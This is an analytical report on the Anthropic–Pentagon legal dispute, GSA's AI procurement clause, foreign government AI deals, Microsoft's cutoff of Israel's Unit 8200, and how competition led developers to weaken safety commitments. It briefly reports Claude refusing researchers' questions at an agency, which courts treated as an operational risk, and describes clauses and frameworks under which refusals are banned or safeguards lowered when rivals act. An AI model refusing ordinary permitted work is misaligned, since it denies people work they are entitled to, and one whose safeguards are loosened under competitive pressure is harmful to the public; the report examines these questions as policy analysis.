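On March 26, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. It blocked the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's boycott and President Trump's order to all agencies. She described the government's conduct as "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as quoted by Chambers, a legal directory that carries law firms' analyses. She delayed the injunction for seven days so that the government could seek an emergency appeal. The government appealed but never asked for an emergency stay.

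She issued her final judgment for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on August 27. She held that section 3252 concerns covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, and that Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Emil Michael had argued in his memo that restrictive terms gave Anthropic an "operational veto" and so met the legal definition. In her view, a supplier does not become an adversary of the United States by insisting on contract terms or asking difficult questions. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions support her reading, because they describe the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile groups.

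The Pentagon had also broken the statute's procedural rules. Hegseth wrote that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that he had considered any, and his letters to Congress did not discuss them. An obvious alternative was to remove Claude through ordinary procurement, with Anthropic's help.

The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it instead. He explained that a reorganization had given his office responsibility for AI risks, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation. His memo was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Judge Lin concluded that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext.

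Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the designation, thinks she underestimated the Pentagon's problem. He argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential product. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms, but a much weaker reason to call the company a potential saboteur, since the Pentagon could remove the uncertainty by changing suppliers.

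### Retaliation and due process

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

The government argued that a position in a contract negotiation is not protected speech. Judge Lin disagreed because Anthropic was also taking part in a public debate about how the government should use AI. Her finding on motive relied largely on the government's own words. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's hostility in the press among the reasons for the designation. The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk from before the dispute became public.

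The government's best answer was that Anthropic would have posed the same risk if it had refused the clause quietly. Judge Lin replied that the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for years without considering them dangerous. Her reply is weaker than it looks because Hegseth had made the clause mandatory in January.

She also gave weight to the orders coming a day after Amodei's public statement. But they also came on February 27, the deadline Hegseth had set three days earlier, so the timing fits punishment for refusing the contract terms equally well.

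The scope of the orders is better evidence of retaliation. A dispute over military contract terms could explain why the Pentagon dropped Claude, but not why the Treasury had to stop using it or why a contractor could not use it in a civilian business. Judge Lin regarded these measures as an attempt to make an example of Anthropic.

On due process, she held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. Damage to a company's reputation does not usually create this right alone, but Anthropic had also lost the right to be considered for government work, which was enough. She relied partly on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". That court held that the Pentagon had to show Hesai its unclassified evidence and hear its reply before labelling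 it, unless there was a particular need for urgency.

A hearing might have changed the outcome for Anthropic too, because the company could have corrected Michael's claim that it was able to disable Claude during a military operation.

### What the judgment leaves the Pentagon free to do

MeriTalk reported that the judgment permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another AI vendor by lawful means. The March injunction had also left it that choice, and expressly did not require it to use Anthropic's products.

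Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had no legal power to order every agency to stop using its technology, because the company had not shown that he had clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. She still found his order unlawful because it was retaliatory and came without notice. A president might therefore be able to order agencies to drop a supplier if he has a legitimate reason and follows a fair procedure.

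### The D.C. Circuit's decision on section 4713

In Anthropic's other case, the D.C. Circuit declined on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the challenge. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the same order, the court called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus for the determination", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

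On September 25, the court upheld the exclusion 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. As the law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (Steptoe, 2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable. Because national security was at stake, it interpreted ambiguities in the statute in the government's favor.

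The majority held that section 4713 does not require malice, so the Pentagon could treat Claude as a risk if it might fail during an operation and cause deaths. Judge Henderson thought section 4713 required the same malicious intent as section 3252, so she would have found the exclusion unlawful.

The wording supports arguments on both sides. Section 4713 refers to "any person" instead of "an adversary", which suggests that Congress did not want to limit the section to enemies. "Manipulate" is also a more neutral word than "subvert". But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the examples before it. A developer that openly trains a model to refuse some requests does not obviously manipulate a product.

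The evidence was fairly thin. According to Steptoe, the court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's assertion that a potential Pentagon operation would violate its terms. The agency was probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to Judge Lin, the CDC was using the commercial version of Claude in 2025, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem when it learned of it. The episode therefore shows little about how Claude Gov would behave in combat.

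The majority's reasoning could also apply to other developers. They too train their models to refuse some requests and change the models' behavior in new versions, and the government had conceded to Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. If an agency doesn't have to show malice, it could exclude another developer on much the same grounds. It would still need evidence that made its fear reasonable, but in Anthropic's case one set of refusals and a dispute over terms were enough.

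### Whether the two courts contradict each other

The majority saw no conflict with Judge Lin's ruling on section 3252, the supply chain statute. It did not dispute her conclusions that the statute requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. It was interpreting a different law, and Anthropic could meet that law's definition without meeting the one in section 3252.

The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the Pentagon had acted against the company, but saw no connection between the two. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and was entitled to do so. Judge Lin had found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the designation Hegseth signed on the same day.

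The two courts were reviewing different measures, so both rulings can stand. The D.C. Circuit's explanation is plausible for an exclusion that covers only Pentagon work, because the Pentagon had by then decided to demand the same clause from every AI supplier. That explanation would not account for the boycott, which the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing.

The courts also disagreed about due process. The majority thought that prompt notice and a later chance to contest the exclusion were enough. Anthropic received the notice on March 4 but told the court that the determination itself did not arrive until March 19 (Anthropic 2026). The Pentagon's decision on whether to reconsider came around June 4, three months after the exclusion took effect. A review that late seems a weak substitute for a hearing beforehand, especially after *Hesai*, unless the need to act was urgent. The urgency is doubtful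 because Michael was still negotiating with Amodei on March 4.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government filed its opposition on November 18. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published on November 20, predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case. It cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are limited support for that forecast, since appeals courts deny most requests for rehearing. But the disagreement over what section 4713 means and the tension with *Hesai* give Anthropic better arguments than most.

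If the court grants the request, it will ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment, but the Pentagon's exclusion will remain in force while the judges reconsider the case, unless they suspend the exclusion.

The government appealed Judge Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The government also had 60 days to appeal the August judgment. A successful appeal could revive the section 3252 designation and Trump's order, but the boycott would still lack a legal basis, because the government has conceded that no statute authorizes it.

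### What contractors can still do with Claude

The orders affected Anthropic before any court ruled on them. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a non-defense contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Judge Lin gave that growth little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company.

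On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer told officials to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days. His memo extended the ban to all contracts with defense companies. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, summarizes the narrower rule that the government described in court.

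Suppose a company is building a missile-warning system for the Pentagon. Its civilian division uses Claude to answer customers, another team uses it on a project for the weather service, and its programmers use it, under an ordinary licence, to write code for the missile-warning system. According to the government's statements, the section 3252 designation would have allowed all three uses. The designation would have applied if Anthropic were a formal subcontractor on the system, for example because Claude ran inside it. The Pentagon could still have told the programmers to stop using Claude, but only on a different legal basis.

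Judge Lin has since struck down that designation, and the rules under section 4713 are less clear. To apply the exclusion broadly, the Pentagon needs to post a formal order on the System for Award Management, the government's database for contractors. Steptoe wrote on October 19 that the Pentagon had still not done so, but expected it to press harder on its earlier instructions to some contractors to remove Claude from certain systems and from what they deliver.

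The Pentagon has also suggested that contractors may not use Anthropic's products on certain systems even outside their government work. Steptoe thinks this may exceed the statute. If the Pentagon applied that view to the missile-warning company, the civilian division might have to stop using Claude on a system it shared with the defense team. A company that depends on military contracts may remove Claude even if the statute doesn't require it, since a court challenge would be slow and could damage its relationship with a major customer.

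The Pentagon itself had stopped using Anthropic's products by October, and neither court's ruling requires it to start again. If the full D.C. Circuit overturns the exclusion, Anthropic will be allowed to compete for Pentagon work again. But while Hegseth's January policy remains in force, any new contract would have to include the "any lawful use" language that Anthropic refused.

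## Do civilian agencies and governments outside the United States accept developers' limits?

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, proposed a contract clause much like the one the Pentagon had demanded of Anthropic. GSA dropped the clause's most sweeping terms in June after suppliers objected, so a developer can still sell to civilian agencies with limits on use. Few other governments have published the terms on which they use AI models, and those documents rarely mention such limits.

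### The low-price deals of 2025

In August 2025 GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of products with contract terms already set. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic win US govt approval for civilian AI contracts* (Korte and Ghaffary) reports that agencies would otherwise have spent months negotiating their own terms. GSA then announced several steep temporary discounts.

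| Supplier | Product | Price | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise, for the executive branch | $1 per agency | One year |
| Anthropic | Claude, for all three branches of government | $1 per agency | One year |
| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | Through 2026 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | $0.42 per agency | 18 months |
| Microsoft | Copilot, for agencies with its top-tier office licence | Free | Up to a year |

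GSA's announcements gave the discounted prices but did not list forbidden uses. The developers' limits may still have applied, since Anthropic's reseller terms for federal agencies kept its usage policy in force.

In September 2025 Semafor reported that Anthropic had turned down contractors working for federal law enforcement agencies because it would not make an exception to its policy for some surveillance of Americans. The agencies included the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Two senior officials told Semafor they suspected Anthropic of enforcing the policy selectively for political reasons, and of keeping its terms vague so that the company could interpret them broadly.

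The complaint about vagueness has some merit, because Anthropic banned domestic surveillance without defining it precisely. The suspicion about politics is weaker, because Anthropic's restrictions on police use predated the dispute and the officials gave no example of a similar customer that had received better treatment. The contractors could choose another model, but officials complained that Claude was sometimes the only leading model cleared for top-secret work through Amazon's cloud.

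### GSA's draft clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) normally accepts much of a supplier's standard licence when it buys commercial software, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. GSA's draft of March 6, 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have reversed that practice for AI. It would have required suppliers to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract.

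The draft also provided that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The clause would override any usage policy that conflicted with it. An immigration agency could therefore have used Claude to suggest whom to arrest, if that use was lawful, even though Anthropic's policy forbids it.

The ban on refusals did not require a supplier to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer would probably have had to switch off a classifier that enforced its usage policy, but could have left trained refusals in place. The draft did not specify what would happen if a trained refusal blocked a lawful request.

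Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) describes the draft as a general version of the Pentagon's demand and a take-it-or-leave-it offer that gave suppliers 60 days to accept or lose their place on the schedule. The terms for joining the schedule were take-it-or-leave-it, but the draft let an agency and a supplier revise the licence for a particular order, so a developer could still have negotiated a specific prohibition if the agency was willing.

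Suppliers objected to the unlimited licence, the ban on foreign components and the informal way GSA was making the rule, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expressed "grave concerns" about the licence in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026).

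The draft also created a practical problem for smaller contractors, because it made them responsible for their AI provider's compliance even if the provider had no contract with the government. Mondaq gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. It would have had to vouch for a model it obtained under standard online terms that it could not negotiate. A false assurance might have exposed it to triple damages under the False Claims Act, which penalizes fraud against the government.

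### From the June revision to the final clause

GSA dropped both the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals in its June 17 draft. The new licence covered only the purposes defined in the contract or order, and only the commercially available features needed to fulfill it. The contractors' association PSC welcomed the narrower licence but objected that developers of open-weight models could not meet some of the duties the draft passed down to them (PSC, 2026).

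Most of the remaining objections concerned other parts of the draft. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia criticized the rules on political neutrality and the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause.

GSA issued the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19. It applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data enters or leaves the model. It does not cover a contractor's internal use of AI. Neither FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* nor MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the final clause restores the lawful-purpose licence or the ban on refusals.

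The final clause still overrides conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But most of the clause concerns data, security and oversight, so usage policies often won't conflict with it. For example, a developer can ban tracking people and still meet the requirement to delete government data when the contract ends.

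A conflict could still arise if the final clause keeps the licence from June. For example, an agency might order a tool specifically to rank suspects, and the contractor might build it on Claude. The licence would cover that purpose because the order defines it, and the clause would override the policy that forbids it. A developer or contractor that wants to preserve its limits should therefore check each order's purpose before accepting it.

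The clause is now binding in contracts that include it. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its own purchasing regulations that lasts until GSA rescinds it or makes it permanent. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts, and GSA planned to include it in a November 6 update to the schedule.

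### Executive Order 14319

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. It directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and neutral, without slanting its answers toward "ideological dogmas", a term the order applies to diversity, equity and inclusion.

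Unlike a usage policy, the order sets conditions on how the supplier builds its product. It binds agencies directly and developers through their contracts. Memorandum M-26-04, which the White House budget office issued in December 2025, requires agencies to put the principles into new contracts for language models. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), the office also asks agencies to make compliance a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, but the office encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable.

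In its March draft, GSA asked suppliers to make "commercial efforts" to follow the order's principles, and in its June draft it required them to ensure compliance. In the final clause, it asks only for "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman said the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*).

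The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause does not define, and can suspend their use at any time. If it terminates an order for cause, the supplier may owe the cost of removing the system, up to 25 percent of the order's value. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worries that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and then refuse to work with the supplier.

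In October 2026 the Pentagon issued its own model contract language, which gives a supplier 15 business days to respond to written notice of a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The same guidance lets officials ask suppliers for their acceptable-use policies, so the order does not prevent a developer from having one. A refusal to write about a disputed political topic might raise a question of political neutrality, but a refusal to track someone normally would not.

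### The United Kingdom and France

The British government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These describe what both sides hope to do together and oblige neither to buy or supply anything. France's agreement with Mistral is a procurement contract, but its full text is not public.

| Agreement | Subject | Legally binding? | Use limits |
|---|---|---|---|
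| UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | Public services, research on the economy, AI security | No | No named prohibitions |
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | Public services, computing infrastructure, AI security | No | No named prohibitions |
| UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Science, education, public services, AI security | No | No named prohibitions |
| France and Mistral, announced January 2026 | Models and services for the armed forces | Yes, as a framework contract | None announced |

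The British memoranda refer to safety and responsible use in general terms. When the government announced the OpenAI memorandum, it named defence, security and the justice system among the areas where it might use AI. The memorandum does not specify which uses in those areas OpenAI would refuse. Any binding limits would come from later purchase contracts, so the memoranda are poor evidence of whether Britain accepts developers' limits.

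France's framework agreement gives the armed forces and several related public bodies access to Mistral's models. The defence ministry's AI agency oversees the work, and the ministry presented the deal as a way to keep control of its data and technology. The models run on infrastructure under French control, so Mistral can probably see little of how the forces use them, much as Anthropic could see little of how Claude Gov was used.

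The known French limits are government policies, which a future government could change without Mistral's consent. The defence ministry has rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2019. In 2021 its ethics committee accepted weapons with some autonomy, as long as commanders set the weapons' limits and remain responsible.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025, Microsoft enforced its terms against a foreign military by withdrawing services from Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit. The case mostly concerned cloud storage, but Microsoft also cut off some AI services.

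On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 kept a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit began using the system in 2022, after its commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. The unit recorded calls across Gaza and the West Bank, and people in it described the goal as "a million calls an hour". Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes in Gaza. Microsoft said Nadella had not known what data the unit planned to store.

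Microsoft had already investigated once, after earlier press reports, and announced in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers and devices.

After the August report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead a second review. Microsoft said that its standard terms would prohibit storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. The investigators examined Microsoft's own records, including accounts, internal documents and employees' messages. They did not open the unit's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy.

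On September 25 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including evidence that the Israeli defence ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions, which ended the unit's access to some storage and AI products. Smith wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology "to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians".

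Microsoft kept the Israeli military as a customer and said the decision would not affect its cybersecurity work for Israel. The surveillance may also have continued. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said the cutoff had not harmed the military's operations.

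The case shows that a supplier can enforce its terms against a state without a court order, if it runs the service and is willing to lose some business. But Microsoft acted about three years after the unit began using the system, and only after journalists had published details that Microsoft's first review missed. Microsoft could deny the unit access to its services, but could not make the unit delete the recordings or stop collecting more.

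Microsoft also had advantages over a developer on an American classified network. It controlled the data centers, and its customer was a foreign government that could not designate it a supply chain risk.

A government can also rule out this remedy in advance. In October 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported, citing leaked documents, that Google and Amazon had agreed not to suspend Israel's access to their services under Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with them, even if its use broke their terms of service. Under such a clause, a supplier that suspended access over a confirmed violation could itself be in breach of contract.

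### The EU AI Act's military exclusion

The EU's AI Act would not have closed this gap, even though much of the archive was in the Netherlands. Article 2(3) excludes systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by armies or private contractors. It also does not affect member states' powers over national security. The French armed forces can therefore use a Mistral-based system for targeting without meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

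The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If the French army lends a system for analyzing drone footage to the police, the Act applies to the police's use, because law enforcement is not a military or national security purpose. A company that sells one system to both armies and police forces must comply with the Act for the civilian version. The hardest cases are likely to involve agencies that do both kinds of work, such as a domestic intelligence service that helps the police investigate terrorism. A search of phone records could count as national security work, which the Act excludes, or as policing, which it covers, and the government would normally be the first to decide which it was.

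## Does competition between developers weaken their commitments?

Competition lets a government choose a supplier that asks for fewer limits. It can also make a developer reluctant to hold back a dangerous model while its rivals go ahead. The Pentagon deals offer some evidence about the effect on contracts, and Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework offers some about the effect on release decisions.

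### What a refusal achieves

A developer that refuses a government's terms loses the contract, but the use it objects to can still go ahead if an adequate rival will supply the same thing.

Suppose a government wants a model to search citizens' location records in bulk. One developer refuses, but three rivals could do the work equally well. If each rival independently has a 50 percent chance of accepting, the chance that all three refuse is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5 percent, so the government has an 87.5 percent chance of getting its searches.

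This makes refusing expensive relative to its chance of preventing the searches. Suppose the contract is worth $200 million, the maximum for each of the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements. A sole supplier that cared only about preventing the searches would refuse if it valued preventing them at more than $200 million. With three rivals, refusing prevents the searches only one time in eight, so the developer would have to value preventing them at more than $1.6 billion.

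The result depends heavily on how many rivals there are, how good they are, and whether they act together. Each rival in the table has a 50% chance of accepting.

| Rivals | Chance that the government finds no adequate supplier |
|---|---|
| One | 50% |
| Three, deciding independently | 12.5% |
| Seven, deciding independently | 0.8% |
| Three that always make the same decision | 50% |
| Three, of which only one has a good enough model | 50% |

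A developer has more reason to refuse a customer if it trusts its rivals to hold the same red line than if it expects them to accept. An explicit agreement to refuse could raise antitrust problems, but developers can give each other some of the same assurance by stating their limits publicly and keeping to them.

A government can also lower the chance that other companies refuse by punishing the first one that does. If the punishment cut each of the three remaining rivals' chance of refusing from one half to one quarter, the chance that all three refuse would fall to about 1.6 percent.

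The arithmetic leaves out some good reasons to refuse. A developer may not want to take part in something it considers wrong, even if others would do it. It may think its model is too unreliable for the job, as Dario Amodei argued about autonomous weapons. A refusal can also delay the government or force it to use a worse model, and it may draw attention from Congress and the public.

### What the Pentagon deals show

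The events of late February look like one supplier undercutting another. Reason's *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its deal later the same day as the government's orders against Anthropic. Google signed two months later, and the Pentagon announced its larger group of suppliers on May 1.

This sequence doesn't prove that competition caused the later deals. OpenAI had held a prototype contract with the Pentagon since June 2025 and had signed a related document on February 6, three weeks before the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. Google's deal amended an existing contract. Both companies might have signed much the same terms if Anthropic had stayed.

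There is better evidence that rivals strengthened the Pentagon's position in the talks. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which had never raised such concerns. If that was true, the Pentagon had less need to compromise.

Hegseth exaggerated how easily he could replace Claude, though. *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* (Valinsky, 2026) reports that Claude had until recently been the only AI model available on the Pentagon's classified network. Trump allowed six months for the transition, which was not enough. Anthropic therefore had about as strong a position as a supplier is likely to get, and the Pentagon still rejected its terms. The Pentagon may have been willing to accept a worse product for a few months because it expected other developers to catch up.

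OpenAI says it signed its deal with the Pentagon partly to calm the dispute. It asked the Pentagon to offer every AI lab the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic, and it told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. Offering every lab the same terms could have limited the damage from competition, because no company would have gained by offering weaker commitments. But OpenAI made this request in a deal that already gave the Pentagon a replacement for Claude. It would have had more influence if it had waited to sign until the government settled with Anthropic.

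The request does not seem to have produced a common standard. Under the reported terms, Google has to help the Pentagon adjust Google's safety filters, while OpenAI kept full discretion over its own. Nobody outside the talks knows whether the Pentagon offered Google the same control and Google accepted less, or whether the Pentagon had changed its offer.

Each company that signed with the Pentagon also made a later refusal by another company less effective. By April the Pentagon already had agreements with OpenAI and xAI, so Google could have withheld Gemini, but the Pentagon would still have had other models for classified work. By May, a refusal by any single company would have made very little difference.

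The eight companies in the May announcement offer different things, however, so they are not equal substitutes. Oracle mainly provides computing infrastructure. TechSpot noted that Reflection had not yet released a model, and that Nvidia's agreement centers on its open Nemotron models, which customers can inspect and modify. Open models have a different advantage for the Pentagon, because a supplier cannot withdraw a copy the Pentagon already has over a disagreement about use.

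A developer can regain some influence by building a much better model. Valinsky reports that the White House reopened talks with Anthropic after the company announced several technical advances, and that Amodei met the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, in April after Anthropic unveiled Mythos. The government's interest in Mythos did not restore Anthropic's red lines, but it shows that the company still mattered despite the other suppliers.

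### Pressure, conviction and revenue

Government pressure, more than competition, explains why all the suppliers accepted some version of the "all lawful purposes" clause. Hegseth had ordered officials in January to put it in every AI contract, so a supplier with no rivals would have faced the same demand.

The treatment of Anthropic added to the pressure. A company considering a refusal in March or April could see that it might lose much more than one contract. When Google signed in April, it had the reassurance of the March injunction but could not know how the case would end. Judge Lin's final ruling against the wider measures came four months later, in August.

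It is also plausible that the companies acted out of conviction. OpenAI says the US military "absolutely" needs strong AI models, and that it had earlier stayed out of classified work because its safeguards weren't ready. In an internal memo quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*, Sam Altman wrote that he wanted to do "the right thing, not the easy thing that looks strong but is disingenuous". Google had dropped its pledge on weapons a year before the dispute and argued then that democracies should lead in AI. These statements fit what the companies did, but a company that signed for the money would probably say much the same.

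The $200 million is little revenue for companies of this size, but the wider market is more attractive. Valinsky mentions that a 2025 budget law gave the Pentagon a large sum for AI and offensive cyber operations, and that technology companies were competing for it. A company that stayed out in 2026 also risked missing the production contracts that can follow a prototype.

These explanations overlap, and the public record isn't enough to separate them for any one company. The best evidence would be a developer's internal discussion of what it would have demanded if no rival had been willing to sign.

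### Rivals in the safety frameworks

Some developers account for competition in their safety frameworks. They argue that strict safeguards on their own model protect the public less if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, because criminals can use that model instead.

| Framework | What a rival's conduct can change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones | It would press the US government to regulate the risk |
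| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Anthropic takes on some stronger duties only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are also careful | It needs strong or clear evidence about its rivals |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable ones | It must confirm the facts, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully increase overall risk |
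| Google, February 2025 | Google's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | None stated |
| Meta, February 2025 | Meta counts a risk toward its thresholds only if its model would "uniquely enable" the harm | None stated |

OpenAI's conditions are the most detailed. Suppose its filters stop 99 percent of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 60 percent. OpenAI could let its own rate fall, but not to 60 percent. These conditions therefore prevent OpenAI from matching the least careful developer, though it could come close if it judged that doing so would barely change the overall risk.

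That judgment is difficult. A second weakly protected model can add to the danger even when a similar one is already available, because attackers can switch to it if the first developer fixes its filters. OpenAI would also be making the judgment while losing customers to a less restrictive rival.

Meta includes the comparison with other companies' models in its threshold, so it does not look like an exception. If people can already carry out an attack with another company's model, Meta's model does not uniquely enable it. Once one developer had released a dangerous model, several others could each use this reasoning to release their own.

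Anthropic broadened its emergency clause. GovAI notes that the original 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer seemed likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version required only that a rival reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

Anthropic previously promised strong safeguards but kept the option of lowering them if rivals did not match them. In the 2026 version of its safety policy, it promises a lower level of safeguards unconditionally and will add some of the stronger ones only if rivals do, or if its lead is large enough to allow it.

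An appendix to Anthropic's policy lists the conditions. Anthropic will delay development and release as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model past its automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop delaying sooner if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with models past the threshold have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed those measures, and delay if necessary to do so.

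Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, though not necessarily by delaying a model. None of these promises requires a delay in the most worrying situation, where several developers are closely matched and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing then.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

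The safety levels in Anthropic's first policy "implicitly" required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The version that took effect on February 24, 2026 no longer contained this commitment.

Anthropic explained the change as a collective action problem, in which companies acting separately all do worse than they could by cooperating. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It was therefore responding to competition it expected, not to a specific case in which a rival had made pausing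 too damaging.

In its announcement of the change, Anthropic gave three connected reasons for restructuring the policy:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower laboratory studies were ambiguous and tended to finish after more powerful models had appeared.
- Governments had moved slowly, and US policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.
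- Anthropic might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from national security agencies.

Only part of this concerns competition. A monopoly would also struggle to interpret ambiguous tests or keep out a foreign intelligence service. But it could pause without losing customers to competitors, so competition made the old promise much harder to keep. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

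Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause.

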